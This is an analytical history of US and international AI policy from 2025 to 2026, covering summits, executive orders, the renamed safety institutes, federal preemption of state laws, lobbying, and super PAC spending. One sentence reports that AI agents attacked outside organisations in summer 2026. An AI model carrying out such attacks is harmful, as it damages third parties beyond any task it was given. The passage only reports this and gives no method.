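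Vance ended with a story about the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, a weapon that was dangerous in the wrong hands and useful in the right ones. In the fuller text of the speech, lmmx's *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (2025), he then acknowledged that safety concerns still mattered, but said that governments now had to focus on the opportunity.

Opponents of AI regulation were delighted by Vance's speech. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised its "full-throated rejection" of the European approach, and Richards (2025), a policy director at the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the move away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. The Los Angeles Times article *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a widening three-way rift over the technology's future. The speech was hostile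 to the way safety advocates had framed the issue, but its concrete demands were mostly about access to markets, content moderation and energy.

### The declaration and the two refusals

The joint statement, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada published with its full list of signatories, sets out six priorities. They include wider access to AI, avoiding concentrated markets, good jobs, environmental sustainability, and AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The only risk the signatories specifically promised to keep addressing was the one that false or misleading content poses to "information integrity". The statement does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

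Reuters reported that the American delegation gave no immediate reason for not signing the statement, and Law Gazette that it declined to set one out. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* says the Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. This account is second-hand, but it fits with the administration's removal of diversity programmes from its own agencies at the time. It also fits the text better than a dislike of safety does, because the statement would have committed the United States to almost nothing on safety.

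The British government's stated reasons for refusing to sign the declaration amounted to a complaint that the text was too weak. A minister, Twycross (2025), later set them out in a letter to a member of the House of Lords, writing that the government had agreed with much of the declaration but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security".

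The complaint about security is accurate, since the statement does not discuss national security, but it is a less convincing reason for refusing to sign. Britain had signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit it hosted, though that declaration has no enforcement mechanism either, and a government can sign a weak text and ask for a stronger one next time. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

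Many people suspected that Britain was trying to please Washington, but Downing Street denied it. "This isn't about the US," a spokesperson said, according to BusinessCloud. The prime minister's office had another concern, which Twycross left out of her letter. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reported that the declaration did not reflect the government's position on opportunity as well as security.

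Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* sets out the diplomatic explanation, that Britain hoped to avoid tariffs, and argues that domestic policy explains at least part of the change. The timing supports this, since the government had published a plan to use AI to drive economic growth in January, a month before Vance spoke. Nobody outside the government can say how much each motive mattered, but neither implies hostility to safety research.

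Legislation is a better test of British intentions than the refusal to sign the summit declaration. The law firm Pinsent Masons suggested that the refusal might be more about signalling to markets and trade partners than a major change in policy. The Labour party had promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, and in July 2025 Twycross still wrote of an "ambition to bring forward AI legislation". But the government's AI update of September 2026 listed no bill for frontier models.

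### The safety report and the Seoul promises

The governments at Bletchley had commissioned a scientific review of the risks from general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and about a hundred experts contributed. They published the *International AI Safety Report* on 29 January 2025, in time for the Paris summit. They reported that experts disagreed widely about the danger that people might lose control of AI systems. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

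The organisers placed the report under "trust", one of the summit's themes, but the leaders' statement does not name it. Its signatories, including the Prime Minister of Canada, instead reaffirmed their support for a separate scientific panel that the United Nations was planning. Bengio's group still published a second edition of the report before the Delhi summit.

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had safety frameworks before Paris. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days around the summit, and Elon Musk's xAI released a draft. Some companies that had signed the commitments missed the deadline, including Mistral, the French company that Macron was promoting. The deadline probably led several large companies to write down rules they would otherwise have written later, or not at all. The Paris signatories commended the two earlier summits but only noted "the voluntary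 commitments launched there". They did not ask who had kept the commitments, appoint anyone to check, or set a new deadline.

Safety researchers and some developers were unhappy with the summit. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it a "missed opportunity" and wanted the next one to concentrate on security risks, economic disruption and keeping democracies ahead in AI. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute made similar criticisms. Amodei wanted both more attention to danger and a lead over China, so "safety against competition" describes the two sides poorly.

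The French organisers had deliberately widened the agenda. Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, opened it by warning that AI's environmental course was unsustainable, and the discussions also covered jobs and the concentration of power in a few firms. The organisers' position was, in effect, that AI posed many risks and Bletchley had dealt with a narrow selection of them. This is a fair point, since people who may lose their jobs to AI have as good a claim on a summit's time as people who fear a pandemic. But it does not explain why the summit's statement mentioned an "observatory on the energy impact of AI" and left out the report the governments had themselves commissioned.

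### Biden's order

The change in Washington had begun three weeks before the Paris summit. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold SB 1047 later used, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order did not let officials block a release. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in 2024 to make the reports routine, but never finished it.

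Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, along with dozens of Biden's other measures. Three days later he signed a replacement that made American dominance in AI the government's policy, called for systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and gave officials 180 days to write an action plan.

The Republican party had promised in its platform of July 2024 to revoke Biden's order, on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. The platform's passage on AI does not mention China. Opposition to restraint does look like a real motive here, though the party seems to have been thinking mainly of the order's rules on bias and discrimination. The revocation also ended the reporting duty for the largest models.

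Some opponents of earlier AI rules now worked on policy inside the government, which gave the opposition what the sociologists call political allies. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's adviser on AI, and Sriram Krishnan joined the White House from Andreessen Horowitz, which had campaigned against SB 1047.

### Two institutes change their names

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change".

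He was largely right. The institute had tested models for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities from the start, and it continued to do so. In July it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Few government programmes come closer to the original concern of AI safety. People who studied discrimination and misinformation had the most reason to object, because the new remit excluded those subjects.

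The American institute changed more. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI would still sign voluntary testing agreements with American companies and look for what Lutnick called demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign systems for hidden flaws and defend American companies against burdensome rules abroad.

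So the centre continued to test models but now also had to promote American industry. That autumn it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it judged weaker and less secure than American ones. The evaluation was useful to DeepSeek's customers, but it was also convenient for DeepSeek's American competitors. A body that has to promote an industry as well as test its products has a conflict of interest, even if its scientists are scrupulous.

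Both governments found "security" easier to defend than "safety". The word suggests enemies, and it kept the institutes out of arguments about censorship. It fits misuse by terrorists or foreign states very well, but it fits unintended harm from a model less well, and a government that takes the new name literally might in time neglect that danger.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The plan, which Sacks co-wrote, argued that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It proposed faster permits for data centres, more exports of American AI, encouragement for open models and the removal of federal rules that held back development. It also proposed steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI laws, an idea that became part of a longer dispute in Washington.

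The plan keeps more safety policy than Vance's speech would lead one to expect:

- CAISI would test frontier models for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.
- The government would fund research on interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does), on control and on robustness.
- Laboratories with federal funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, so that nobody could easily obtain the makings of a dangerous virus.
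- Federal agencies would prepare to respond to AI incidents.

America's AI Action Plan conceded that the inner workings of frontier systems were "poorly understood", and warned that this could make AI hard to use in defence and wherever lives were at stake. Safety researchers had been making the first point for years, but the government now cared about unreliable AI chiefly because it might slow adoption by the armed forces. Interpretability research is equally useful whatever the reason for funding it.

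The plan places no duty on developers. They may choose whether to offer their models to CAISI, and they would not have to publish a safety plan or report an incident. The administration kept testing but gave up compulsion, which is a clear defeat for restraint, although not for safety research.

The document refers to rivalry with China throughout, and its title refers to a race, but the administration's conduct does not fit a policy of putting that race first. In the same month it let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, an AI chip it had blocked in April, and in December it allowed sales of the more powerful H200. Officials argued that Chinese companies would then depend on American chips. They may, but a government that feared losing the race above all else would hardly have let its rival buy what it most lacked. Commercial interest explains these decisions at least as well.

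The United States signed the declaration at the New Delhi summit, after refusing to sign the one in Paris. The New Delhi text was voluntary and created no new authority over AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the summit that the administration would "totally reject global governance of AI". The administration was evidently willing to sign a joint text as long as it created no rules.

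### An accord without guardrails

In September 2026, after AI agents had attacked outside organisations during the summer, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to pace its own progress. Within two days, according to Axios, Trump had rejected guardrails for AI, saying the only one it needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Later that month he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News.

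This is the plainest rejection of restraint by any official in this history. It is a claim about who should decide, not an argument about China, costs or bad drafting. A president who wants no rules may still want to be able to call a company and tell it to stop.

His administration then did two things that are hard to reconcile with his words. On 25 September, after Trump had met President Xi Jinping, it announced a channel for the two countries to tell each other about AI incidents, and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Reuters reported that the Chinese government's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". As announced, the arrangement provides for talks but sets no limit on what either government may build. It still undermines the common argument that rivalry makes any agreement with China impossible, an argument weakened further because the US government had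 itself used that rivalry to justify going faster.

On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies agreed to maintain internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so a company that ignores it risks embarrassment and the president's displeasure. SB 1047 would have made the outside audit compulsory.

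Trump had said he would name someone to oversee the accord. Five days after the signing, Gizmodo reported, he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". As intelligence chief, Clayton has considerable influence over companies that want government contracts and early warning of foreign attacks, but he has no power under the accord to make any of them delay a model.

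## Lobbying in Washington to override state AI laws

The White House accord is voluntary, so state laws remain almost the only American rules that can compel an AI company to prepare for a catastrophe. Much of the industry has been trying since 2025 to get Washington to override them. Congress refused twice that year, and President Trump then tried to get a similar result by executive order.

### How preemption works

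Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also bar states from making any laws on a subject. Lawyers call both preemption. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* gives two examples. When Congress deregulated the airlines, it barred states from regulating prices, routes and services, and the Clean Air Act restricts state rules on emissions from new cars.

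A federal rule can be a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more, or a floor, which lets them go further. Congress can also block state laws without writing a federal rule. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, distinguishes ordinary preemption, where a federal law replaces state laws, from a moratorium, which only suspends states' authority temporarily. The industry's first big attempt to override state AI laws was a moratorium.

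The fights in California help explain why AI companies wanted Congress to override state laws. Companies had spent months fighting SB 1047 and won a veto, then faced SB 53 a year later. According to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, states had nearly 100 AI laws in mid-2025 and nearly 1,000 more proposals pending. Most bills fail, but companies have to track all of them. One act of Congress could override all these laws and bills, as well as any written later. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state rules in return for working voluntarily with the federal government.

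### The ten-year moratorium

On 13 May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of the Republicans' budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *GOP sneaks 10-year halt to State-driven AI regulation into budget bill*. States could still have passed such laws, but would have had little reason to. The clause set no federal standard to replace the state laws.

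The moratorium would have affected far more than laws on frontier models. In her *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, listed laws at risk, including bans on software that landlords use to set rents, civil penalties for faked election videos, and rules on how state agencies buy and use AI. Victims of AI-generated sexual images could have lost the right to sue, although criminal laws against such images would have survived. Cantwell opposed the moratorium and had reason to read it broadly, but its phrase "automated decision systems" is very broad.

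Republicans chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, whereas most bills need 60 votes to end debate. But everything in a budget bill must affect federal spending or revenue, and a ban on state laws hardly does by itself. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator who wanted a single national rule, told Fortune (2025) he was unsure the House text could get through. The Senate's version therefore made the moratorium a condition for federal broadband grants. According to Reason, the June text tied it to $500 million in new funding.

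Senator Ted Cruz of Texas championed the proposal, and some technology leaders welcomed it. The coalition against it was unusually wide. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* describes a letter from a majority of Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, and appeals from parents whose children had died after harm online. AI safety groups also opposed the proposal, but they could not have persuaded the Republican governors by themselves. The clause was broad enough to threaten state laws that mattered to people with no interest in catastrophic risk.

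One of them was Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which had passed a law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices. She and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt certain state laws, but the deal collapsed during the final round of votes, as Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* recounts. Blackburn then joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 on 1 July, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it.

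Cruz supported preemption but voted with the majority in the 99 to 1 vote, since by then he had withdrawn his compromise and the cause was lost. So people are wrong to cite the vote as showing that 99 senators opposed preemption. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. He had an interest in saying so, but the vote does not disprove it, and the industry had good reason to try again.

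### The defence bill and the executive order

In November 2025 Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". On the 20th, congressional Republicans began a last-minute attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. They had not published their text when Bullock (2025), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, wrote about it four days later. This attempt also failed.

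Trump signed an executive order on 11 December. Its official text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), complains of "50 discordant" state standards and gives these instructions:

- The attorney general must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and make the states that have them ineligible for part of their federal broadband money.
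- Other agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission must explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".
- The president's advisers must draft a preemption law for Congress.

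A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order works through lawsuits and money. In *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray expected the administration's legal theories to meet significant obstacles in court. The order spares child safety laws only in its passage on the draft legislation. Although it is often described as sparing them altogether, nothing in it stops the task force from suing over one.

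The agencies were slow to act. The Justice Department created its task force on 9 January 2026, but the Commerce Department had still not published its list by late June, more than three months after the deadline, according to an article for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) by Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group. Until the list was published, no state could lose its broadband money for being on it, and the communications regulator had no date from which to start. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a draft statement that a federal regulatory scheme overrides a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026)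 still called the statement a proposal in late November.

### Colorado and Minnesota in court

A lawsuit against Colorado's AI law achieved a great deal without a judgment. The law, passed in 2024 and due to take effect on 30 June 2026, required companies to take reasonable care that AI systems used in decisions about jobs, education or health care did not discriminate. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April, and the Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later.

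National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* sets out the claims made by xAI and the Justice Department. xAI argued that the law would force it to change what its chatbot Grok says, violating the right to free speech. It also argued that Colorado was regulating business in other states, since the law applied to any system that affected even a single Colorado resident. The Justice Department argued that the law itself discriminated, because it exempted the use of AI to increase diversity.

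On the day the department intervened, Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement. The Washington Legal Foundation counts this as the task force's first win and reports that the court fully blocked enforcement three days later. But no judge had decided whether the law was constitutional when Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement on 14 May. EPIC complained that the new law, which relies mainly on notices to consumers, dropped important safety and testing requirements. Colorado politicians had been unhappy with the original law for two years, and the lawsuit put them under time pressure to replace it.

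In August the department sided with xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make nude pictures of real people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view in someone else's lawsuit.

Neither case is about catastrophic risk, but xAI's argument about states regulating beyond their borders would matter for frontier models if a court accepted it. California's SB 53 also applies to developers wherever they train their models.

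### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It would have required them to write a safety plan, publish a redacted version and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. Penalties could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

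Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, days after Trump's order, but only after the sponsors agreed to amendments, which the legislature passed in early 2026. The amendments brought the law close to SB 53. They limited the main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept the 72-hour deadline, while California allows 15 days, and added an office in its financial regulator to oversee the developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

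Companies had lobbied hard against the original bill, and the weaker version looks like another partial victory for them. But it also undercut their best argument for preemption, because Hochul modelled it on California's law, so a company that complies with one has already done most of the work of complying with the other. Illinois has since added its own frontier safety law, SB 315.

### What Congress offered in exchange

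The administration turned back to Congress in 2026, and on 20 March the White House published a framework for legislation, described in the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation power* (2026). States could still use their general laws to protect children and prevent fraud, and could decide where data centers go. But they "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", or to penalise a developer when someone else uses its product to break the law. These limits would rule out most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

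The first serious bill combined limits on state AI laws with federal safety requirements for the largest developers. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have blocked state laws on how developers build AI, while leaving states free to regulate how people use it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the largest frontier developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. Penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day.

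On paper, the draft federal bill was stricter than SB 53 because it required audits, which SB 53 does not. Under the previous year's proposal, states would have given up far more and got nothing in return. Labour unions and consumer groups quickly objected to the draft, and a commission of House Democrats rejected it within hours, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported. Anthropic wanted courts to read any preemption narrowly. Both the audits and the freeze on state laws would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

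Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into smaller bills. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, which would require safety plans, incident reports and outside reviews. In exchange, states could not place "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas. According to Trahan's office, the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December.

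The bargaining changed when Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they took at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act, perhaps without Obernolte, so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her version would also add audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. A federal minimum like this would be close to the opposite of the preemption the industry first asked for, though someone would still have to decide which state laws count as stronger.

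Trump can veto a federal AI bill. Overriding him takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House if every member votes and 67 in the Senate, and the Democrats are well short of both. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes the threat of a veto will produce a light federal law. If the two sides can't agree, the state laws stay in force. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) notes that the executive order and its task force stay too. Democrats took full control of six more state governments, so the states will probably pass more AI laws while Congress argues.

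### One rule or fifty

The case for a national rule is strongest for the laws that AI safety advocates care about most. A developer sells the same model everywhere and cannot sensibly train a separate one for each state, so the strictest large state ends up making policy for people who cannot vote there. A pandemic caused with the help of AI would also spread across state borders, and the federal government has classified intelligence and weapons scientists that a state attorney general lacks.

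Conflicting rules can also be expensive. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a December 2026 panel where Matt Schruers, the head of a trade association, gave an example from online safety. He said some states require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He added that such costs burden small businesses most, and that some might leave a state altogether.

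On the same panel Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, argued that states had acted because Congress had not, and that they can try different rules and let Congress copy what works. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, so he and Schruers disagree less than their sides usually seem to. But he objected to blocking state action even temporarily, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". A state can amend a bad law at its next session, and Congress has not yet passed a general AI law.

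Alan Butler of EPIC added that courts can already strike down a state law that conflicts with a federal one, without Congress overriding every other state law first. That is a good answer to the worry about contradictory duties, but it doesn't address the expense of filing similar reports in several places.

State laws on privacy and hiring differ a good deal. Those on frontier safety still differ little, since New York copied much of California's law and both exempt small companies from the main duties. A patchwork of state laws is a reason to replace fifty rules with one national rule, but the 2025 moratorium would have left no rule at all. Many state officials would accept a national rule. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for a comprehensive framework, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress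 to protect Americans from unchecked AI development* (2026).

### What the lobbying records show

US law requires organisations that lobby the federal government to report each quarter what they spend and which subjects they raise. OpenSecrets, a non-profit that compiles the reports, counted 158 organisations lobbying on AI in 2022, 458 in 2023 and 648 in 2024, all before anyone proposed the moratorium.

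OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Each spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent far more, about $24 million in 2024 and $26 million in 2025.

These figures are a poor measure of how hard anyone lobbied for or against preemption. Companies do not have to divide their spending by subject, so Meta's total includes its lobbying on privacy, competition and children's use of social media. They also do not have to report which side they took. Anthropic and OpenAI spent about the same in 2025, but Anthropic publicly opposed the moratorium. A hospital chain that asks how Medicare will pay for AI scans counts as one organisation lobbying on AI, and so does a charity that asks for stricter rules.

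These records omit much of the effort, including lobbying in state capitals, advertising, grants to think tanks and a chief executive's dinner with the president. Spending on super PACs, which may raise unlimited sums for elections, appears in other filings. The records do show that hundreds of organisations had started lobbying on AI. By May 2026 policy analysts were telling Broadband Breakfast that large technology firms were increasingly lobbying for a federal standard that would override state laws (*AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026).

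### Questioning the advocates' motives

In 2018, Seth Baum predicted that companies would pay to spread doubt about the dangers of AI once it was profitable and rules threatened the profits. Both conditions held by 2025, but the best-known attacks on safety advocates mostly concerned who funded the advocates and what they stood to gain.

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The foundation was funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and had close ties to effective altruism. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to remote catastrophes and steer it towards licensing rules that suited OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had ties to the foundation. Horizon replied that it was independent of its funder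 and did not promote a policy agenda.

The funding was real and deserved reporting, but nobody has shown that it changed any legislation. Two months later Politico reported that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and other companies were helping to pay for a different set of AI fellows in Congress, which suggests that the problem is Congress's reliance on outside money for expertise.

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of the AI systems the company was building. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets its regulators to serve its interests. Andreessen had accused the people he called Bootleggers of the same thing.

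Clark said he found the attack perplexing. Dario Amodei answered a week later that the company agreed with much of the administration's AI policy and would prefer a national standard. He added that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted smaller companies. This is a strong reply as far as that law goes, because a law that exempts start-ups does little to hurt them. It does not rule out self-interest, since a company that markets itself as careful may well gain from rules that its large competitors find more burdensome. Sacks faced a similar accusation because his venture capital firm had AI investments, and he denied any conflict of interest.

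In Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's plan to become a more ordinary business, the company sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, said in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had brought one to his home. OpenAI wanted information about any links to Musk, and documents about SB 53, which Encode was sponsoring. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics, and said that Musk did not fund Encode. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog called the Midas Project, said that he had no connection to Musk and that OpenAI had asked for his group's communications with journalists and congressional offices.

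Jason Kwon replied for OpenAI that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. He said Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position, so it was reasonable to ask who funded it and whether the two had coordinated. He added that process servers are often sheriff's deputies, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. This is a fair explanation for the questions about Musk and Encode, but it is harder to see what a state safety bill had to do with a dispute over OpenAI's corporate structure, or why the company needed to know which reporters a watchdog had been talking to. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on "mission alignment", wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", and said he was possibly risking his career by saying so.

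None of these three attacks depended on AI being safe, but others in the same camp did dispute the danger. Andreessen had called fear of AI a moral panic in 2023. In August 2025 Sacks posted that "Doomer narratives were wrong", arguing that leading models had stayed close in ability instead of one racing ahead to superintelligence. Baum had expected this kind of argument about evidence, but Sacks was offering his own reading of events, and there is no sign of a company paying scientists to manufacture uncertainty as the tobacco firms had.

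One likely reason is that the companies had already acknowledged the risk. OpenAI's chief executive had signed the extinction statement, and the company had published its own framework for dangerous capabilities, so a campaign to deny the risk would have contradicted OpenAI. Attacking a critic's funding avoids that problem, and can persuade a legislator who thinks AI is dangerous as easily as one who does not. Baum's test for politicised scepticism also includes asking who is paying and what they want, so advocates who use it against the industry can hardly object to being asked the same, though they can object to accusations made without evidence.

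## Election spending for and against AI regulation, 2025 to 2026

While lobbyists asked Congress to override state AI laws, some of the same companies and investors began spending on congressional elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the launch of Leading the Future, a network of political groups that wants light regulation. Supporters of stricter rules then set up a rival network, Public First, and Anthropic became its largest donor.

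AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to Molly White's tracker, cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Groups that wanted more regulation spent at least as much as those that wanted less.

### The crypto industry's example

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies and their investors had used to fight regulation of their industry. In 2024 Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, and he lost. Ohio had been moving towards the Republicans for years, so he might have lost anyway. But Fairshake claimed the credit, and other politicians had to wonder whether a vote to regulate crypto would bring $40 million of hostile advertising.

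Fairshake also gave smaller sums to many candidates of both parties who were almost certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes this as a way to reward loyalty and improve the super PAC's win rate. A high win rate makes the threat more frightening, even if the money changed very few results.

The people behind the two groups overlap. Josh Vlasto, who leads Leading the Future with the Republican strategist Zac Moffatt, had advised Fairshake, as NOTUS reported. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, had given $70 million to crypto super PACs in the previous election cycle, according to the Brennan Center.

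### How Leading the Future works

HR NEWS (2026), in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, describes a network with four parts:

- Leading the Future, the main super PAC, collects the money and passes most of it on.
- Think Big spends on Democratic candidates.
- American Mission spends on Republican candidates.
- Build American AI, a non-profit, can run advertisements about policy without naming its donors.

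In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) found from filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees campaign finance, that the main super PAC had paid out about $52 million by early November 2026, including $20 million to its arm for each party. The advertisements named only the arm that paid for them, so voters who saw one might not have learned that a single group of donors was supporting both parties.

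The largest donors were Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders, and Brockman and his wife, Anna. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, and Ron Conway, an investor who usually supports Democrats, also gave. Meta did not join them and started its own super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, which partly targets state AI laws (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

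The amount Leading the Future had to spend is unclear. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported the network's announcement that it had raised more than $140 million by April, but in June WYSU (2026) reported just over $75 million. The larger figure probably includes pledges and money for the non-profit, and an announced total may reflect how powerful a group wants to look more than how much it can spend.

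Leading the Future says it wants one national framework for AI instead of different state laws. After its best-known victory, it called for "strong and smart guardrails" to protect children, users and communities. Its critics think it uses this language to hide that it wants hardly any rules. Almost everyone in this fight says they want some federal law, but Leading the Future differs from its rivals in demanding that federal law preempt state laws.

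The network also obscured where its money went. Think Big and American Mission paid newly created Delaware companies more than $30 million for services ranging from advertisement production to consulting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept. In May the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained to the FEC that these payments concealed the real suppliers. Leading the Future said its methods were legal. The FEC has too few members to rule on the complaint.

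### Public First and Guardrails Alliance

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in late 2025. It wants stronger safeguards for AI and opposes overriding state AI laws. Carson told NOTUS that he wanted candidates to be able to discuss AI policy without fearing that a "Death Star" would arrive to destroy them. Public First therefore exists largely to counter Leading the Future's threat to such candidates, a tactic that group copied from Fairshake.

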